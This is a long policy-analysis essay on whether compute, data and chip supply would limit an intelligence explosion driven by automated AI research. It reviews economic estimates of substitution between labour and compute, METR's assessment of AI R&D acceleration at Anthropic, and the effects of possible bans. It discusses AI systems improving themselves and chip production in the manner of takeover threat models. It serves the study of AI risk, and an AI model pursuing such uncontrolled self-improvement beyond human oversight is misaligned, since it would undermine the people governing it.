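Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure σ for AI research itself. In their model, if σ is above 1, whether an explosion happens depends on the returns to research effort, r, as in the simple growth model. If σ is below 1, extra AI labour cannot produce an explosion. One would happen only if each discovery made the next proportional improvement easier to find, which they consider implausible. In that case, a fixed team of humans would set off an explosion too.

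Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. A company that wants to minimize its research costs shifts towards whichever input gets cheaper, and σ measures how strongly it shifts. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages and the company's compute per employee rises by 2 percent, σ is 2. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and rental prices for the chips each company was probably using.

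The baseline version gives a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. The second version assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, so the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. It gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

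A hypothetical example shows how much one modelling choice can change the estimate of σ. Suppose that over some years a company's headcount and wages stay the same, the price of compute falls tenfold, and both its largest training run and its research compute grow a hundredfold. In the baseline version, the company responded to a tenfold fall in the price of compute by buying a hundred times as much per employee, which implies very strong substitution (σ = 2). In the second version, a near-frontier experiment needs a hundred times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much, and the company runs the same number as before. Since the company replaced none of these experiments with labour despite the higher cost, this version implies σ = 0.

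It is hard to tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate closer to nine to one for the same company and year. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the slope if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, both results are off. The second is especially vulnerable because a constant ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

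The baseline σ estimate of 2.58 is also less solid than it looks. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but when they calculated compute prices differently, the estimate fell to 0.89, below the threshold for an explosion to be possible. They add that if raw compute were the right input, controlling for training compute should not have changed the estimate, but it clearly did. In their later paper with Cunningham and others, they call the findings "inconclusive".

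### What a small experiment can predict

Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ on whether a researcher can learn what works in a huge model by testing a tiny one. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *Small-Scale Experiments* by looking for scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's error falls as its size and training data grow. Earlier researchers who used small models had found such laws unreliable. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 million to 34 million weights, fitted a law to the results and tested its predictions on a model with 268 million.

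The law appeared only after they had tuned the training settings exhaustively. They saw no pattern when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size. A rough pattern appeared with 64, and the law was accurate with 256. Small models were far more sensitive to their settings than large ones. The work is tedious but takes little computing power, because the smallest models train in under an hour on a single chip. They also used this method to study where in the network to place the layers that keep its internal values in a stable range, a question that had once occupied the field for years, and found which arrangement works better as models grow.

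If this works at the frontier, a shortage of chips would do less to slow automated research. AI systems can supply the labour for the hundreds of dull, careful runs it requires. But the largest model tested was nearly four thousand times smaller than one with a trillion weights. Lourie and colleagues also found that small errors compound when extrapolating exact numbers, and they expect research on training data to need different techniques.

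Some improvements may not show up in small experiments. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains in large training runs but relatively small gains in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes much of the past gain in efficiency to innovations of this kind, and infers that limits on compute would make them harder both to use and to discover. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation, that developers may have found algorithms suited to enormous training runs because they were planning such runs. With a fixed stock of chips, developers would have had a reason to look for other kinds.

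### Davidson's replies

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated how much computing power would limit the speedup from automating AI research. It used a figure from one manufacturing study, which found an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.7 between labour and capital. At that value, even unlimited labour would make AI research only five or six times faster. Tom Davidson responded in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

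Davidson thinks factories are a poor guide to automated research. Economists estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, but automated research would change that ratio by a factor of thousands. Most of the estimates also cover short periods. A factory that hires more people this year has no machines for them, but over decades it reorganises around the workers it has, and long-run estimates are closer to 1. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in weeks. These are good reasons to doubt a ceiling of five or six, but they don't show that the ceiling is higher.

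The factory figures also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them more capable. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if everyone in a company were as good as its best employee.

Davidson's most technical reply is that research depends on the number of experiments rather than the amount of compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the number of experiments can grow even if the supply of chips doesn't. Sceptics answer with Whitfill and Wu's second version, in which only near-frontier experiments count. Better algorithms don't increase the number of these experiments, because the frontier model gets more capable at the same rate. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run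 has fallen over the past decade, since the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it hasn't. However, the number of researchers rose sharply over the same period. At σ = 2/3, ten times the labour still more than doubles the pace of progress, so the growing workforce could have kept progress from slowing even as the bottleneck tightened.

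Davidson also finds the ceilings themselves hard to believe. At σ = 0.5, trillions of superintelligent researchers would only double the pace of software progress, even though they could redesign every experiment, optimise every piece of code and look for methods that need no large runs. Davidson considers any ceiling below tenfold implausible. The AI researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were less sure. They expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck even with abundant AI labour, and their answers suggested that overall progress might become between 2 and 20 times faster, a range that extends well below Davidson's tenfold threshold.

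Davidson guesses that σ is between about 0.83 and 1, and argues that within this range compute hardly affects the early stages of an explosion. This slightly understates the effect of compute. With a thousand times the labour, the formula gives a pace of 10 at the low end of the range and 32 at the high end. With 100,000 times the labour, the gap is much wider, from 20 to 316. Davidson puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 percent, and defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year, with no new hardware.

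### Returns to research when compute takes a share

Compute can stop the loop from accelerating even at σ = 1, where there is no ceiling. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill show how in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), published by Epoch AI. They first estimated r in three subfields, using publications as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. Chan and colleagues give the 90 percent intervals as roughly 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning (training by reward) and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1 and so excludes a loop that fizzles out.

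Ho and Whitfill then allow for compute. AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on compute and a third on people. If they divide that money efficiently, those shares show how much each input contributes to research. At σ = 1, doubling labour without adding compute then multiplies total research input by only 2^(1/3), a 26 percent increase. This divides the effective returns by three, so 1.9 becomes about 0.6, and all their estimates fall below 1.

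Chan and colleagues calculate how fast software would improve if compute were not a limit. They average Ho and Whitfill's results, assume full automation, and find that each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. The calculation leaves out the sudden jump in research labour when AI takes over, which would make the acceleration happen sooner.

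If the same calculation uses Ho and Whitfill's one-third share for labour, the trend reverses, and each doubling takes about 46 percent longer than the last. The loop would not sustain itself, but it could still speed up software progress at first. If automation multiplied research labour by a hundred, the first doubling would take about 16 days and the first six would take ten months in total, compared with 27 months at today's pace. The seventh would be the first to take longer than a doubling does now.

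These estimates of r could be too high or too low. Chan and colleagues point out that they come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the added compute. Forethought, in an article mainly about data, says algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing, which would cut r from 1.2–1.9 to 0.6–0.95. The estimates may also be too low, because most ignore gains made after the first stage of training. Counting publications can also mislead, because ideas cross between fields. For example, language models depend on a type of connection between layers that owes much to work in computer vision.

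Ho and Whitfill conclude that experiments are needed more than further estimates from old data. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and seeing how much each group discovers, testing whether algorithms that win in small runs also win in large ones, and measuring how much of past software progress came from better data. Testing at frontier scale would require a frontier company's chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much cheaper method, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, σ is low.

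### Data

Better algorithms may also need better training data, and much of the progress researchers attribute to algorithms may come from improved data. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Mathematics and coding depend less on internet text because models can train on problems with checkable answers, and AI research shares some of that advantage. In biology, the answer may come from a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

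Forethought expects data to slow an intelligence explosion without preventing it. It is least concerned about the amount of data, because more efficient software reaches the same capability with less data, and researchers can reuse one dataset in many experiments.

Data quality is harder to improve. Companies now do this largely by collecting what people already know. For example, OpenAI reportedly paid more than a hundred former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. An AI that outperforms every expert has no better expert to copy, so it has to create better examples itself, by thinking for longer or by inventing problems whose solutions it can check.

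New methods bring a further difficulty, which Forethought calls the paradigm tax. AI systems understand the transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If automated researchers invent a replacement, no such material will exist, and present-day systems need far more examples than a person does to learn something new. They could therefore match human researchers at working with transformers but be worse than them at working with the replacement.

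Forethought replies that both handicaps slow every step by about the same proportion. If the step from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI would have taken four months and the next step one month, data problems might stretch them to six months and a month and a half, so the second step would still be faster than the first. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

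This works only if the handicap stays the same size. If examples became harder to construct and check as AI moved further beyond human experts, the handicap would grow and affect later steps more than earlier ones. A reader of the article objected that good research depends on taste, a sense of which ideas are worth testing, and that keeping this sense up to date in a changing field may itself require learning from few examples. Acceleration might then have to wait until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Forethought accepts that data could delay the full automation of AI research in the first place, because examples of good research judgement are scarce, while coding data is abundant.

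### How strong the case for an explosion is

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, and think the importance of data varies by field. They have only indirect evidence about tasks that resist automation, and no direct evidence on whether slow processes would slow the loop. The most important slow process is training, which can take three months or more for a frontier model, though developers can also improve a finished model repeatedly without starting again. They conclude that there is "a coherent pathway" to an explosion, consistent with what researchers know so far.

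The evidence supports that modest claim, but it does not support treating an explosion as the default. The tenfold speed-up in 17 months requires r to stay near its central estimate and compute to impose no limit, and Ho and Whitfill's own adjustment for compute alone turns that acceleration into a slowdown. The sceptics' numbers are no more certain, since the strongest of them, a σ near zero, depends on a ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to assume. In a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, two of Cunningham's co-authors similarly write that the evidence for each proposed bottleneck is less than overwhelming and that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

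### What each answer would mean for a ban

If computing power tightly limits research, automating AI research is less dangerous and banning it achieves less. Automated researchers might double or quadruple the pace of software progress, but they could not make it keep accelerating. Most further progress would depend on the supply of chips, which none of the bans restricts. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes furthest in this direction. In its model, algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute and not on research labour, so a ban on automated researchers would have no effect.

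If labour can replace compute, or small experiments are good enough, a ban on automated AI research removes the fastest route to superintelligence. When the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 1, 900 times the labour makes research 30 times as fast, so automated researchers could do in two weeks what would take the human staff more than a year.

Both conclusions assume a fixed stock of chips, but a compute overhang would build up during a ban. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, or tenfold in two years. The two inputs play the same role in the production function, so when σ is low, a shortage of researchers holds back progress just as a shortage of chips does. If σ = 0.5 and a ban keeps research labour constant, the tenfold increase in chips over two years raises the pace of progress to only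 1.8 times its starting level, because there are too few people to use them. With the same chips, unlimited AI researchers would raise it to 20 times the starting level. Lifting the ban after two years could therefore multiply the pace by eleven, compared with at most two if it were lifted on the first day.

The gap widens like this only if the extra chips allow a larger number of useful experiments. If companies use them to train ever larger models, and only experiments close to that size are informative, the number of useful experiments stays the same, and lifting the ban after two years still only doubles the pace.

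## How far human-led research, more computing power and better chips can carry AI

None of the three bans would stop people from buying chips, training larger models or having ideas. Until about 2025, people did nearly all AI research without AI, so progress up to then is the best evidence of how far AI can advance without automated research.

### What past progress consisted of

Training compute is the easiest part to measure. For frontier language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Developers ran more chips at once, trained for longer and bought better chips. Higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The cost of a training run rose about 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which multiply to 5.2-fold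 annual growth.

Software efficiency, the A in the formula for effective compute, is much harder to measure. Anson Ho collected the published estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). One common method measures how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. Few models have the same capability, so comparing one unusual pair can give an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a 240-million-fold efficiency gain per year. Other researchers fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho did this in an earlier paper but had to assume that every company's software was equally good at any given time, an assumption Ho now calls clearly false.

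The results vary accordingly. Tadepalli uses an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the required compute halves every 8.4 months, which is 2.7-fold progress a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies three methods to newer models and gets 6-fold, 10-fold and 20-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold. Ho's best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, though Ho says the guess might change from day to day.

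With compute growing fivefold a year, the choice of software figure decides how much of the growth in effective compute came from chips:

| Software gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Share due to compute (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 70% |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 59% |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 41% |
| 50-fold | 250-fold | 29% |

A tenfold gain in efficiency every year is hard to reconcile with the models' designs. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient. Its design differs from GPT-2's, but not obviously by enough to explain a gain that large.

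Better data probably explains a lot of the gap. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, finds few true algorithmic advances with massive impact in the preceding three years and thinks the gains from better data dwarf those from most other algorithmic advances. Developers moved from raw web pages to filtered text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks customers care about. Ho gives an early example, DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one. It kept 97 percent of the larger model's capability with 3 percent of the training compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the larger model, and imitation alone cannot take a developer past the model being imitated.

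Data quality may also matter less for frontier models than small experiments suggest. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found that better data greatly improved the small models they trained, but they suspect that a big model has enough spare capacity to absorb a lot of low-quality data.

If better data explains part of AI's past progress, that progress may not have been purely human, because a model that writes training text for another model is already helping to build AI. An assistance ban would end this practice, while a delegation ban would end it only if writing data counts as research. Under the strictest ban, human researchers would therefore probably progress more slowly than they did in the early 2020s, even with the same chips.

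### Gains that grow with scale

Ho's other explanation is that some algorithms save more compute in larger training runs. The main evidence is in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT. They trained small models, with at most 29 million weights, and swapped out the innovations of the past decade to see how much compute each one saves. Most changed the requirement by less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the savings imply that a modern network needs about 22 times less compute than the best design from before 2017, but because they overlap, the team measured only an eightfold reduction.

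The older design, the LSTM, is a network that reads text one word at a time. The transformer replaced it after 2017, and the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to training runs of the size common in 2017 gives a factor of 77.

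Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, at 2023 scale, efficiency has risen about 3,360-fold since 2012. The move from the LSTM to an early transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training text contributed a factor of 3.7. Everything else they include contributed a factor of 2.6. The transformer and the 2022 correction, which both help more at larger scale, make up 88 percent of the gain in logarithmic terms. At very small scale, all the innovations together, including better data, raise efficiency less than a hundredfold.

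A formula shows how this can look like steady invention. If G is the transformer's advantage over the LSTM and C is training compute, then roughly

G = g × C^k,

where g is a constant and the paper's growth rates imply a k of about 0.35. When compute grows fivefold in a year, G grows by 5^0.35, or about 1.75-fold, even if nobody has had an idea since January. When compute stops growing, so does G.

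Under a ban, human researchers with growing compute would therefore keep gaining from ideas they already have. A cap on compute would slow AI progress more than it seems, because it would also slow the measured progress of algorithms. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates this effect from figures in an earlier version of the paper. Between 2017 and 2025, algorithmic efficiency rose about 21,400-fold with the actual growth in compute, doubling every 7 months. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, which is tiny by modern standards, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. Nearly all of that 155-fold gain comes from the transformer itself.

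Forecasts that multiply the growth of compute by the historical growth of software can overstate human-led progress, because the extra gain exists only in comparison with the LSTM, which no frontier developer would use today. Suppose a company that already trains transformers buys a hundred times as many chips. Its effective compute rises a hundredfold measured against its present models and five hundredfold measured against the LSTM, but the additional factor of five doesn't make the new model any better. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can improve by 63 percent a year against the LSTM and not at all against an ordinary transformer. People have to keep finding new designs or better data for software progress to continue on top of compute growth.

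It is uncertain how fast effective compute would grow under human-led research. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and the size of the model stay fixed. If compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute would then grow 8-fold a year, compared with 50-fold on Ho's best guess. Gundlach's figure leaves out most of what developers have gained from data, so the true rate for human-led research probably lies somewhere in the very wide range between the two.

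The experiments were small. The LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ operations, and Ho objects that drawing conclusions about modern training runs requires a "heroic" extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. A better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap. But the paper counts one recent innovation, networks that use only some of their weights for each word, as a flat twofold gain, while Forethought cites measured gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues also judge algorithms only by how well a model predicts text, so their totals leave out the later stages of training, which have produced some of the largest recent gains.

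### The pace since reasoning models

The effect of those later stages is visible in the Epoch Capabilities Index. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best conventional models gained about 6 points a year. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's analysis of data up to the summer of 2026. GPT-4 scored 126, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026.

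The evidence that AI progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for when it did. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that growth in the same index rose from 8 points a year before April 2024 to 15 points a year afterward. It also reports that progress on METR's time-horizon benchmark, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, sped up by 40 percent in October 2024.

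Whichever date is right, people caused this acceleration. When the first reasoning models appeared, AI was writing only a few percent of the code at Anthropic, the company with the best published figures. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved as much on some benchmarks as they would have with ten times the compute. So human researchers roughly doubled the pace of AI progress with one family of ideas, shortly before automated research began in earnest.

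Gains in AI since early 2025 mix human work with AI work. Over that period, AI took over most of the coding at Anthropic. At OpenAI, contributors to the Codex coding tool merged very-high-effort code on about 2 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 percent a year later, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Nobody has a control group of researchers who worked without AI, so the human contribution is hard to measure separately.

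A crude comparison is possible between periods with less and more AI help. OpenAI's reasoning models rose from 137 in September 2024 to 147 in April 2025, or about 18 points a year, with only slight AI help. From then to June 2026, the best score rose by about 13 points a year, with far more AI help. The earlier period covers only seven months and a handful of models, and the first reasoning models may simply have made the easiest gains. Still, AI coding had not visibly sped up progress by mid-2026. Either it added little, or it offset a slowdown in what human researchers could achieve without it. The difference matters for a ban, because in the second case human-led progress would by now be well below 14 points a year.

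### Whether compute can keep growing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that if training compute kept growing fivefold a year until 2030, the largest models would get about 3,000 times more than in 2026. In 2024, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined limits from power, chip manufacturing, data and the delays inside very large clusters of chips. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is about 400 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, one of the largest runs of 2025.

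Electric power has not yet stopped developers from building larger data centres. The power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use* (2026), and developers can build a gigawatt-scale site in about two years. The largest known site in November 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Data centres for the models of 2028 are already under construction, so a ban passed in 2027 would come after work on them had begun.

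Chip supply is a tighter limit. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year in late 2026, down from about sixfold in 2023. The leading developers want their computing power to grow faster than that. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute was rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

The two companies can outgrow the industry for a while because they started with a small share of it. At the end of 2025 they used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips, according to a tentative count in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20 percent share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 percent within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry does. For their compute to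 keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its spending on chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That spending was already close to 1 percent of world output in 2026.

People disagree about whether anyone will lend that much. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion and concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for chips alone, but Broadcom, which helps to supply the chips, guaranteed most of that sum. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on the largest guaranteed part and wanted 8.5 percent on the part without a guarantee, which would also be repaid last. Google gave similar support for the data centres. Having suppliers guarantee the loans that pay for their own products works well while demand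 grows, but the arrangement can fail all at once if demand stops growing.

The Information described capital in 2026 as the main bottleneck, ahead of chips. A gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and meeting one projection of 2030 demand would take nearly $7 trillion. The August case study shows that lenders were willing to lend then, but it can't show that they will lend ten times as much.

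Longer training runs can't contribute much more. A company chooses its chips and training recipe at the start of a run, and would have better ones if it waited. If the two together improve by a factor of e^g a year for a given budget, the run that yields the most effective compute by a fixed date lasts 1/g years. If chips improve 1.49-fold a year and software tenfold, that is about four and a half months. If software improves only threefold, it is eight months, so slower software progress under a ban would make somewhat longer runs worthwhile. Frontier runs already took about three months in 2025, so lengthening them offers a one-time gain of less than threefold.

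*Slowdown After 2028* argues that developers will have used up the useful natural text by about the time growth in training compute slows. It forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so progress comparable to that of the six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. Compute would then grow about 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year instead of fivefold, which is close to what better chips alone would deliver with no increase in spending.

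Even flat spending would add a lot of compute, because each year's money buys better chips and the old ones keep running. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If spending stayed flat from then on and chips kept improving at the recent rate, the stock would still grow about 14-fold in five years, ignoring chips that wear out. If the stock kept tripling every year, it would grow about 240-fold. Epoch AI therefore expects no "wall" when the leading companies run out of room to expand.

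For a ban, when training compute grows matters more than how much it grows in total. A thousandfold increase takes a little over four years if compute grows fivefold a year, and 13 to 17 years if it grows 1.5- to 1.7-fold. Human-led scaling is in its fastest years now, and it would still be near its top rate if a government introduced a ban in 2027. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concluded in 2025 that the scaling trends could continue to the end of the decade. The most credible reasons it gave for a departure from them included investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy, and it also listed the automation of AI research.

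### Chip design and chip factories

AI could lift some of these limits without touching AI research. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, compares the loops that run through software, chip technology and chip production. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, better chips run more and better AI, and that AI designs the next chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories, down to mining the raw materials. The authors attach very rough numbers to each:

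| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to grow | If a ban covers only AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about three months to train a new model | 50% | 12 factors of ten | stops under a delegation or assistance ban |
| Chip technology | many months to refit factories and print chips | 65% | 6 factors of ten | keeps running |
| Chip production | years to build new factories | 80% | 5 factors of ten with energy captured on Earth | keeps running |

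A ban would leave the slower loops running, and these are also more likely to accelerate. In the past, doubling all the inputs to chip research has produced about five doublings in computing power per dollar. By the formula for the software loop, returns of 5 would make each doubling take only 57 percent as long as the last. The real returns would be lower, because those inputs included laboratories and machines as well as thought, and because chips are nearing the limits of present designs. Present chip technology can deliver only about two of the six factors of ten.

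Delays matter more here than returns do. A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but by the paper's estimate it takes about a year to print as many chips as already exist. One of the paper's scenarios comes close to what a ban would leave. In it, the software and chip technology loops are too weak to make progress accelerate. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually becomes very fast only because automated factories are added. Regulators would have years of warning and could see the factories being built.

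The paper's higher odds (75 percent for software and chip technology together, 90 percent for all three loops) don't apply under a ban, because both assume that the software loop is running. A ban would also delay the start of the chip loops. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect software research to be the first job that AI takes over completely and factory work the last, because factory work needs advanced robots and covers a huge variety of tasks. An AI that can run a whole chip factory would be very capable, and under a ban human researchers would have to build it.

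Partial automation could matter earlier. In the model of the economy as a network of industries, having AI take over little more than a fifth of chip research was enough to produce explosive growth eventually. So a law that forbids AI from improving training recipes but lets it design processors would block the fastest feedback loop while allowing one that may be more likely to produce explosive growth in the long run. The law would also be hard to apply to programs that make existing chips run a neural network faster, because writing them can be considered both chip work and AI research. Patel and Han count such programs among the most important innovations of recent years.

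### The argument from human breakthroughs

Extending the trends above assumes that progress continues as before, but a single human idea could upset them. *Why a research ban?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that the 2017 paper introducing the transformer set off the whole era of language models by making it practical to train useful AI on specialised commercial chips. Nobody knows whether AI that can do AI research is one such breakthrough away or five. The page concludes that better algorithms are "just as deadly as better hardware" and calls for the law to restrict human research as well.

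The human brain supports this argument more strongly than the transformer does. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a person's learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as many. So there is some way to learn far more from far less computation, and a researcher who found one that works on chips would need no larger data centre than companies already own.

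But nothing in the record of language models looks like that. Even the transformer was a modest improvement at first. In the small experiments behind the MIT paper, it cut the compute needed to reach the easiest target by a factor of about eight. It became revolutionary because developers gave it thousands of times more compute over the following years. Ho thinks innovations with a huge payoff at constant compute are probably hard to find, or somebody would have found one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds that the gains from smaller optimisations always reach a limit, since each one adapts a model to a particular size or type of chip.

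This reply is strongest if compute stops growing, and none of the bans would stop that growth. Forethought argues that larger training runs make good ideas easier to notice. In 2026, even a badly built transformer might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a good one, so researchers who had missed the transformer until then would be unlikely to keep overlooking it. Larger runs may also make some ideas useful that are useless today. Reasoning training may be an example, since it seems to work poorly on small models, which rarely solve a problem correctly and so give the training little to reinforce.

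The frequency of such ideas is harder to estimate. The MIT team found long periods of refinement between rare changes of design, and the transformer was the only change of its size from 2012 to 2023. If ideas of that size arrive at random about once in twelve years, the chance of at least one during a ten-year ban is a little over half. This rate is very uncertain because it rests on a single event, and it could easily be too low, since there are now many more researchers and far larger experiments than in 2017.

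## Evidence from inside AI companies on what AI researchers add

A ban introduced today would remove whatever AI already adds to the pace of research. Published models' scores are little help in measuring that contribution, because they were not visibly improving faster by mid-2026, even though AI was by then writing most of Anthropic's code. The companies have better evidence, including scores for unreleased models and staff members' memories of how long the same work used to take.

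### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of access to the company, from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, and limits the claim to well-specified tasks.

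Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the stated interval is too narrow because it covers only the error in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

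Unreleased models explain some of the difference from the public record. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. Including the internal models makes a lasting change in that rate more plausible and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

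METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

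Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. The figure is a subjective judgement by people who saw the data, and they call it substantially uncertain.

Anthropic's estimate of the overall effect is similar in size. In a public report in August, the company said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2x and said this was more likely too high than too low, according to Brinsa. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private version.

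### Labour, compute and Greenblatt's formula

METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but a company can also spend more compute on experiments. Two researchers' ideas bear on how much credit that deserves. Ryan Greenblatt proposed a formula for the pace of software progress P,

P = L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labour, C is research compute, and all three equal 1 at the start. Ten times the labour makes progress 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as fast. Ten times the compute makes it about 2.8 times as fast, and ten times both makes it ten times as fast. In the terms used for compute bottlenecks, this is the case of σ = 1, with no ceiling.

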